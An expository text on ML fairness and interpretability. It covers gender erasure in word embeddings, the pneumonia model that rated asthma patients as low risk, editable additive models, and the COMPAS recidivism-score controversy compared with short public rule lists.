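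GN-GloVe is the more instructive failure for the transparency argument because it was meant to be readable. One number in each vector stands for gender, as Lipton's idea of decomposability would require. Yet a classifier predicted a word's gender lean from the other numbers with 96.53% accuracy, so a reader who assumed they were free of gender would be wrong. The readable part of a pattern may therefore be only a fraction of it. Someone who corrects only that part, then checks the result with the measure that first exposed the pattern, will find nothing wrong.

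### Erasing a property from every linear classifier

Hard debiasing computes its gender direction from ten pairs of words that are gendered by definition, but stereotyped words may also differ along other directions. Later methods start from labelled examples. One of them, iterative nullspace projection (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until prediction fails. It may have to remove many dimensions, which also removes useful information.

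Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that the repetition is unnecessary if the eraser makes the average vectors for women and men equal. A linear classifier computes a score a · x + c from a vector x, so its average score for each group is a · (the group's average vector) + c. If the two average vectors are equal, every linear score has the same average in both groups. Belrose and colleagues prove that, under the usual (convex) measures of error, no linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores x. They also prove the converse, so an eraser that blocks all linear classifiers has to make the averages equal. Their formula does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors. For a property with two values, it removes a single direction, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal variance.

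A nonlinear classifier can still detect gender when the averages for women and men are equal. Suppose the edited vectors contain a number that is −2 or 2 for women and −1 or 1 for men, each equally often. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gives the number no weight. But a nonlinear classifier can identify every woman, because only women's numbers are more than 1.5 away from zero.

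Linear erasure can also leave bias behind when the application is linear. Belrose and colleagues tested their method on a linear classifier that predicted people's professions from online biographies, which the language model BERT had turned into vectors. They measured how much the share of correct predictions differed between women and men in the same profession. Erasing gender cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

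*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. In a dataset with equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, women might make up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons. A linear score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their sex, would then average 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, so it would reveal gender. An eraser that makes those two averages equal must either remove the difference between nurses and surgeons or introduce a difference between women and men in the same profession. The paper proves that this conflict arises whenever a two-valued task and a two-valued attribute are associated. It also tests the *LEACE* formula with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. With all four models, the erased attribute remained detectable among pictures with the same task label. The paper proposes equalising the averages within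 each task label instead. This preserves more of the task, but someone who knows a person's profession can still guess their gender from it.

### Nonlinear erasure and its price

Blocking nonlinear classifiers usually requires removing much more than blocking linear ones. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a smaller space where the whole distribution of vectors, not just the average, is the same for each gender. In their strongest result on GloVe word vectors, they kept 125 dimensions, and a neural network's accuracy at predicting a word's gender lean fell from 100% to 51.8%. The correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

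The loss of accuracy was greater for the biographies. Keeping 150 dimensions lowered gender prediction from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, profession accuracy was 54.1%. No setting is best for every purpose, so users have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduce the loss by training two networks together. An encoder turns the original vector into a new one, and a decoder reconstructs the original from the new vector plus the person's gender. Training penalizes any statistical dependence between the new vector and gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can leave it out without making reconstruction harder. On biographies encoded with BERT, accuracy at predicting profession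 stayed at about 74% when accuracy at predicting gender was about 56%. With a newer model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, the figures were about 81% and 63%.

Simai and colleagues prove that their method would work perfectly if certain ideal conditions held, including that gender is independent of all the information worth keeping. They call this assumption idealised, and it clearly fails for professions. They also warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless its users know in detail how the data was generated.

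### Does bias in the vectors predict bias in applications?

Researchers who edited embeddings generally assumed that reducing bias in the embeddings would reduce it in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on hundreds of trained models. They made embeddings more or less biased by dropping selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then built applications on these embeddings and compared the association test's effect size with how much the applications' performance differed between groups.

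One application identified the person a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. For the pronoun task, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText, an embedding method that also uses fragments of words. Hate speech detection showed no consistent relationship, and a few correlations were negative. Even the direction of the bias could depend on the embedding method. Before any editing, the English detector's precision (the share of flagged posts that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

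Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test hard debiasing, but they predicted that it would improve the association score without affecting the applications, because it leaves the clusters of neighbours intact.

Part of the mismatch between bias in embeddings and bias in applications comes from the choice of test words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association tests built from the words in the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even at an association score of zero, the pronoun system's accuracy score (F1) differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the reverse effect in a language model, where a strong correlation disappeared once the two kinds of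 bias were measured on different datasets.

Studies of newer language models also disagree. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave Llama, Falcon and Mistral models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. They measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the model's choice, first from the probabilities of the next words and then from its answers to a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. The size of the bias could still differ a lot between them, as in Llama 3 70B, where it was 22 percentage points by the first measure and 10 by the second.

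Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether models that associate surnames with social status also let surnames affect their decisions. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, estimated the social status of people with various Chilean surnames. Seven gave clearly higher estimates for surnames typical of the elite than for common ones. The models then scored otherwise identical candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. For five models the surname's effect on these scores was negligible, and none consistently favoured elite names. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated surnames with status most strongly, but surnames had almost no effect on its decisions. The correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate it well.

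The two results are compatible. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same measure twice, which makes agreement likely, whereas Abdullah X gave the models relevant evidence about each candidate that could outweigh a surname. A developer who edits a model's representation therefore has to test the application as well, because the effect on decisions can't be inferred from the representation alone.

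## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the 1990s, a medical research project in Pittsburgh used several methods, including if–then rules that people can read line by line, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of the learned rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, although asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous.

### Predicting who could safely stay at home

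Treating pneumonia in hospital costs on average 18 to 28 times as much as treating it outside hospital, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The project's researchers therefore wanted a model that doctors could consult when a patient arrived, to help them admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

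*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record had 46 inputs, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Of the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

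One of the eight methods was a rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A typical rule rates a patient as high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. When conflicting rules apply to a patient, the program adds up the strengths of the rules on each side. The versions Cooper and colleagues tested had 90 to 427 rules, so a doctor could understand any single rule but would struggle to follow the whole model.

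*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) made the asthma rule famous. Caruana had worked on the original project. The rule accurately described the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But treating them at home on a model's recommendation would take away the care that had made them low risk. Testing on held-out patients could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

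Ambrosino and colleagues described the underlying problem in 1995, though they did not discuss asthma. Their data included only hospital patients, so their model learned to predict death in hospital. Anyone who used it to decide whom to send home had to assume that patients who did well in hospital would do equally well elsewhere. They recognized this problem because they knew where the data came from, and it affects every model trained on those data, whether or not the model is interpretable.

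### Why the project did not use its neural network on patients

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the project's most accurate models, as measured by AUC. This is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the networks led by only about 0.02. The project's researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

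Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight. The neural network had about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues considered the difficulty of inspecting what such networks have learned, or of adding medical knowledge to them, a weakness. Nobody had observed the asthma pattern in the network, but the team inferred that it must be there because the simpler methods had learned it from the same data.

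The team could have repaired the network too, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about errors they had not found. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and therefore look like low-risk patients. The rule learner had exposed one such pattern, and the more accurate network might have learned others that did not appear in the rules.

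Choosing the readable model meant accepting lower accuracy, and therefore misjudging more patients. Many of the same researchers, including Caruana, later tested 11 models on a second group of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. A neural network predicted deaths and severe complications best, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that even small improvements in accuracy would matter for a disease this common.

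### Generalised additive models

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a method that largely avoided this choice. A generalised additive model with pairwise terms has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

where p is the probability of death. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which converts a probability into a number that can take any value, and b is a constant. Each one-input term is a curve that gives the number of points to add or subtract for each value of that input. Logistic regression allows only straight lines, whereas these curves can bend or jump. Each two-input term is a surface, which Caruana and colleagues display as a heat map. In the pneumonia model, for example, the extra risk from cancer is greatest in the youngest patients, while among patients without cancer the risk rises with age. Separate curves for age and cancer could not represent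 this.

The training program builds the curves from many small decision trees, each of which uses only one input. It then looks for pairs of inputs that help explain the remaining errors. For the pneumonia model, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave 56 terms in all. The researchers repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients and averaged the results. They used how much the results varied to give each point on a curve a rough error bar.

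They used the same split of the 14,199 patients as the 1990s project. They also tested the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
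| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive models were as accurate as, or more accurate than, random forests and boosted trees, which combine too many decision trees for people to follow. This supports Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate on tables of meaningful data. The comparison includes no neural network, but the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

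In the second task, the records had 3,956 inputs, and the finished model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each one raised an individual patient's risk, then read only the top six for each of three patients. This explains single predictions well, but a reader will miss a faulty term unless it ranks high for one of the chosen patients.

Medical researchers still use the method, now in a software version called the explainable boosting machine. *HearteXplain* compares it with seven other methods for predicting acute heart failure. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* uses it in mental health care for Aboriginal women around childbirth, partly to avoid post hoc explanations. Researchers disagree about whether it is as accurate as opaque methods. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based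 mortality risk score* tests it on health records from Ontario and describes it as giving up accuracy for explainability.

### Finding the asthma term and changing it

An invented patient shows how the editing works. Suppose the constant is −2.2, which on its own corresponds to a risk of about 10%. The patient's age adds 0.2, rapid breathing adds 0.3, and the surface for age and breathing adds another 0.1. The chart for asthma has just two values, +0.05 for patients without asthma and −0.45 for patients with it. This patient has asthma, so the total is

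−2.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.45 = −2.05

and the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^2.05), or 11.4%. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 15%, this one goes home. A doctor who looks at the asthma chart will see that the bar for "yes" is lower than the bar for "no", and can change it without touching any other term.

| Asthma term for this patient | Total | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
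| −0.45, as learned | −2.05 | 11.4% | Home |
| 0, term removed | −1.60 | 16.8% | Hospital |
| +0.45, redrawn by hand | −1.15 | 24.0% | Hospital |

The training program shifts every term so that it averages zero across the training patients. In the example, the asthma term averages zero if 10% of the patients have asthma, because 0.1 × (−0.45) + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0. Removing a term therefore leaves the average score unchanged.

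The real effect was smaller than the invented one. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimate from the same pneumonia data that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%. That is about −0.22 on the log-odds scale and would reduce a risk of 12% to about 10%.

Caruana and colleagues mention setting the asthma term to zero or to a positive number. Zero treats asthma patients like everyone else, which probably still underestimates their risk at home. A positive value would be closer to the truth, but its size has to come from medical judgement or other data. Neither the model nor its accuracy on the old records can show which option is better. Asthma patients in those records did die less often, so a correction that makes the model safer for deciding admissions will tend to make its predictions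 on those records slightly worse.

### Other suspicious curves

The additive model also gave a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma, since these patients may also seek help sooner and receive more aggressive treatment. Lengerich and colleagues reported that the odds of death were more than 30% lower for chest pain, a larger reduction than for asthma, and 18% lower for chronic lung disease.

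According to Caruana and colleagues, the staff of the 1990s project had not recognised either problem. This suggests that people can miss problems even in models they can read. The staff had readable rules and a readable regression, and they knew that treatment could make a dangerous condition look safe, yet they caught only one of the three cases. Putting a complete set of charts on one scale probably made the other two easier to find, although the people reading the charts in 2015 already knew about the asthma case.

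Some odd curves came from the way hospitals recorded the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found no patients in that range. The database had recorded a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or missing. Risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86 and dropped after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in insurance might explain the first jump, but they could not tell whether the second was real. They thought the drop probably came from having very few patients that old.

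### Why deleting the asthma input can fail

A developer who distrusts the asthma term might delete asthma from the data and train again. The pneumonia records show why this may not work. One of the 46 inputs is the number of chronic diseases a patient has, out of ten that the records also list separately, and asthma is one of the ten. Anyone with the other columns can therefore calculate the missing one:

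asthma = number of diseases − sum of the other nine disease inputs

An additive model can use this relationship without any pairwise terms. If it subtracts 0.5 for every disease in the count and adds 0.5 for each of the other nine, these changes cancel for everyone except asthma patients, whose score falls by 0.5. Training might not find exactly this solution, but it is available and fits the data. The charts would then include no asthma term, and the only traces of the asthma effect would be a disease-count curve that is too low at the right-hand end and nine disease terms that are each somewhat too high.

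Inputs correlated with asthma, such as wheezing, can carry some of the same information. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining will change the curves for correlated inputs. It is therefore safer to keep asthma in the data during training, so that its term can capture most of the effect, and then set that term to zero. Even then, any apparent benefit of asthma that the wheezing term has picked up stays in the model.

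### Risk curves that reveal treatment thresholds

Lengerich and colleagues use these misleading patterns as evidence about medical care. Suppose the danger from a substance in the blood rises steadily with its level, and doctors begin an effective treatment once the level passes a round number. Patients just above that threshold may then do better than patients just below it. The risk curve drops suddenly at the threshold if doctors follow it strictly, or rises to a peak and then declines if they follow it loosely. Either shape may mean that patients below the threshold would also benefit from treatment.

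Their program searches for jumps and peaks. It tests for a jump by replacing the curve around the suspected threshold with a straight line and measuring how much worse the model then fits the recorded outcomes. For peaks, it looks for places where the slope changes from upward to downward. Repeating the training on random samples of patients shows which results are stable.

They applied it to three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, together spanning about three decades. In all three, the risk of death rose when blood sodium exceeded the healthy range but fell again above 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above 155 died less often than patients at 145. In the newest records, which include treatments, doctors gave more water and electrolytes at these high levels. Creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, showed a similar pattern. Risk was highest between 3 and 5 milligrams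 per decilitre, and the use of continuous dialysis-like treatment rose sharply at 3 and at 6. Other irregularities, including jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, faded over the years.

The treatment records make this explanation more convincing here than for the pneumonia data, but Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies could show that the thresholds cause the patterns. Some jumps may also come from the method itself. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 in one of the same collections and attributed them to treatment thresholds. When they replaced the real outcomes with ones simulated from a model with a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225.

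### Editing tools for doctors and data scientists

Caruana's group later built GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit the curves with a mouse. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes tools for flattening part of a curve, drawing a straight line across it, forcing it to rise or fall steadily, or deleting it. As the user works, the program recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the change affects. It also records every edit and the user's reasons for it.

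A physician and several researchers used the program to edit the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero, which they considered a cautious first step, and smoothed the sudden rise in risk at age 87 because it could cause slightly younger patients to miss out on care. They also raised the risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. In the sample of 5,000 patients loaded into the program, this last edit affected 28 people, most of them women, and reduced accuracy by 0.0004. Another physician edited a model that identifies children who need treatment for sepsis, using the program to remove small dips in risk at high temperatures. The physician feared that a child with a temperature in one of those dips might not trigger the model and might die. Wang and colleagues reported plans to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital.

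Seven data scientists tried the program on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. They all enjoyed using it but disagreed about what to change. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt than to applicants with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because people without loans have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one to make the curve move in a single direction and the other to avoid lowering people's scores for having no debt. A third left the pattern alone, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that anyone with access to the model could add whatever relationship they liked.

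The program makes it easy to repair a model, but users must judge which changes to make. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its safeguards can't stop someone from introducing a harmful bias. Neither the hospital examples nor the loan study tested whether the edits led to better decisions.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Different training methods can produce different additive models from the same data, but a reader usually sees only one. Chang and colleagues compared several methods on ten datasets. On average, the AUCs of the four best types of model differed by less than 0.002, yet their charts could lead to opposite conclusions. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, one tree-based model (AUC 0.745) showed no effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while a model built from smooth curves, or splines (AUC 0.743), showed a strong effect.

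The model without a race effect came from a method that, at each step, updates the curve for whichever input reduces the error most. If a strong input already carries most of the information in a weaker one, the weaker input may get no curve. Chang and colleagues point out that the chart for race can then be flat while its effect appears in the chart for a proxy such as postcode. The standard explainable boosting machine updates each input's curve in turn, which spreads an effect across all the inputs that share it. On the same records, it showed a clear race effect. Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread effects this way for finding bias, because a reader has more chances to see it.

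Using fewer inputs can also harm small groups. One test used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The method that favours strong inputs had a 5% higher error (cross-entropy) than the standard method overall, but a 19% higher error for the smallest racial category. Removing sex from the standard model increased its error by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

Accuracy is a poor way to judge which model's curves are right. Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' inputs but generated new outcomes from five models whose curves they knew, then measured how well each method recovered those curves. In each test, the best method scored 100 and the worst scored 0. The table shows each method's lowest score across the five tests on the pneumonia data, next to its AUC on the real outcomes.

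| Method | AUC, real outcomes | Lowest score for recovering curves |
|---|---|---|
| Flat curves with occasional steps (FLAM) | 0.853 | 64 |
| Boosted trees, one input each (XGB) | 0.850 | 60 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.853 | 40 |
| Smooth curves (splines) | 0.852 | 4 |
| Boosting that favours strong inputs | 0.847 | 0 |

Splines predicted almost as well as the best methods but came close to last in at least one test. The explainable boosting machine, which Chang and colleagues rank first overall, was also well behind the leaders here.

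The asthma effect appeared in the rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model, and Lengerich and colleagues report that their estimates for asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease hold across different types of model. Weaker effects are less certain, so a flat chart for race or sex in a single additive model is little evidence that its predictions are free of bias. A reviewer should train several kinds of model and compare their curves.

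## Recidivism scores: a proprietary formula and a short public rule

The pneumonia team found the asthma rule because they could read their own models. COMPAS, a set of scores that US courts and parole boards have used to estimate whether a person will reoffend, may also be simple enough to read, but its developer treats the formula as a trade secret, so outsiders had to argue about racial bias in the scores without seeing how the program calculates them. Researchers have since found short public rules that predict about as well as COMPAS, so we can now ask what people could have settled by reading the formula.

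### What COMPAS calculates

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a newspaper-style investigation from 2016, describes COMPAS as a product of the company Northpointe (now equivant) with 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the rest come from records. Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* adds that most of the questions assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending:

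score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide does not give the weights or explain how the answers combine into the last three inputs. The program converts the result to a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

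A defendant named Loomis challenged this secrecy in Wisconsin, and the state's Supreme Court rejected his claims in 2016. *Layered Opacity* (2022) quotes the court's observation that Loomis could check whether the answers on his report were accurate, even though the company did not disclose how it weighed them. The court also stressed that the score was only advisory.

### Why both sides could be right about bias

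ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. It treats a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| Outcome and score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
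| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the scores were biased against black defendants.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects that conclusion. The company compared people with the same rating instead of people with the same outcome. Of those rated medium or high, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also argues that ProPublica failed to show bias. However, a high rating meant a lower risk for women than for men.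 ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Each side's percentages follow correctly from the same table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how they are connected:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value that Northpointe compared, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score doesn't flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

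In each of two hypothetical groups of 100 people, the score flags 60% of the reoffenders (FNR = 0.4), and 60% of the people it flags reoffend (PPV = 0.6).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 40 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 24 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 20 | 16 |
| All non-reoffenders | 50 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

For group A the formula gives a false positive rate of 50/50 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, and for group B it gives 40/60 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.27. Group A's rate is higher because it has more false alarms and fewer non-reoffenders. Lowering it to 27% without changing the PPV would mean missing 60% of group A's reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

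In the Broward data, the base rates are 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If white defendants had a base rate of 51% but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would rise from 23% to 38%, most of the way to the 45% for black defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important mistake in the two-year data, so these rates may be off, but the formula holds for any rates.

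Chouldechova estimates that lowering the black false positive rate to the white level, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 59% for both groups, would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group. But with separate cut-offs, two people with the same score could get different ratings because of their race.

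The effect of this imbalance depends on how courts use the rating. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a low rating the minimum penalty and everyone else the maximum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the average penalties for black and white defendants equals the gap between the minimum and maximum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If that gap were 12 months, black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who do not.

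### Three rules that match COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that searches for the best short rule list. A rule list is a series of if–then statements in which the first one that applies decides the prediction. On the Broward data, CORELS typically produced this list:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending.
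2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences on record, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences on record, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

CORELS minimises the sum of error and model size that Rudin recommends, here with a penalty of 0.005 for each rule. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the program builds lists from the top. Later rules can't change the predictions that earlier rules have made, which lets it rule out many lists early. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.350, and a partial list of three rules has already misclassified 34% of the defendants. However that list continues, its total will be at least 0.340 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355, so the program discards every list that starts this way. Once it has checked or discarded all the possibilities,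 it has proved that no list of the allowed kind has a lower total on the training data than the best one it found. It usually finds that list within seconds and completes the proof in about ten minutes.

Angelino and colleagues split the records of 6,907 defendants into ten parts and tested a rule list on each part after training it on the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Predicting that nobody reoffends would be right about 54% of the time. When the researchers let CORELS use race, none of its best lists used it. The lists still had much higher false positive rates for black defendants than for white defendants, as COMPAS did.

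A reader could not discover that disparity from the rules alone, because it depends on how age and criminal records differ between the groups. ProPublica found the disparity in COMPAS through an outcome audit, which compares a system's results across groups without examining how the system works. Reading the rules does reveal other problems. For example, they predict that a 21-year-old woman with two prior offences will reoffend but that a 19-year-old woman with three will not. Anyone can spot this inconsistency and ask for a correction.

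### Whether readability costs accuracy

The CORELS result supports Rudin's argument that a dataset usually allows many equally accurate models, at least one of which is probably simple. Angelino and colleagues also report that their lists were as accurate as random forests. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) cites further studies in which complex methods predicted reoffending no better than simple ones.

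COMPAS is not very accurate, though. ProPublica found that when only one of two defendants reoffends, COMPAS puts that person in the higher risk category about 64% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe itself cites as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. If no model predicts well, the inputs may contain little information about who will reoffend, in which case a simple model loses no accuracy. This is good evidence for using simple models to predict recidivism, but weaker evidence for using them where prediction is easier.

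The comparison also favours CORELS in two ways. First, CORELS learned from other Broward defendants, whereas Northpointe did not build COMPAS from this dataset. The company criticised a similar 2018 study for lacking an independent validation sample. Second, counting correct predictions ignores the difference between a score of 5 and a score of 10, which a judge might find useful. It also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, although Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

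*Simplicity Creates Inequity*, a 2019 paper by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, raises a more theoretical objection. Rudin and colleagues reply that the paper starts with one complex rule and examines the effects of simplifying it. A developer could instead look for a different model that is accurate, simple and fair from the start. This is possible in principle, but developers have to find such a model for each dataset. The CORELS list is simple and as accurate as COMPAS, yet it has the same kind of imbalance in its errors.

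### What outsiders could not establish

A secret model is also hard to reconstruct because many similar models exist. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out parts of the COMPAS formula from the Broward scores, starting with the effect of age. According to the guide, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. So a person with no earlier arrests and the lowest value on every other input should have the lowest possible score for their age. The lowest scores at each age should therefore show the effect of age alone.

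For general reoffending, those lowest scores, before conversion to the 10-point scale, fell by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, 0.032 per year up to 50 and 0.021 per year after that. They would fall on a straight line if the guide's formula were exact. Northpointe replied that the guide was an informal description for practitioners and was not meant to cover transformations of the inputs. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the guide contains an equation, which reporters and practitioners could reasonably take literally.

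Rudin and colleagues also used the age result to challenge another ProPublica finding, an estimate that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later offending. They considered the estimate invalid because they thought ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published regression actually uses three age bands. But the middle band runs from 25 to 45, and the median age in the data was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Age differences within a band could therefore still look like an effect of race.

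Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated age effect from each score and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race. Adding race to a random forest reduced its typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They inferred that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This test gives limited reassurance, because even a noticeable difference between two groups barely changes the typical error. About half of the defendants were black. If their scores were 0.2 points higher than those of otherwise similar defendants, taking race into account would lower the error by about as much as the researchers observed. For a person under 33, being three or four years younger has an effect of the same size. The gap could also come from something other than race, since the researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on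 education, work and substance abuse.

Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records and very low scores. One had 40 prior charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and the lowest possible score for violence. Without the formula, they could not tell whether such a score was a mistake. Northpointe pointed out that they had counted charges where COMPAS counts arrests, a mix-up that a public formula would have prevented. When they repeated part of the analysis with arrests, the link between criminal history and score became somewhat clearer.

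This uncertainty can harm people in prison. Glenn Rodríguez noticed an error on his COMPAS form after he had been refused parole, but he could not show that it had changed his score. Northpointe argued that every agency using its scores has full access to the inputs and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not have this access. Judges may also wrongly assume that a score reflects the current charge, which COMPAS leaves out. A man with no record who faced a kidnapping charge therefore received a score of 1.

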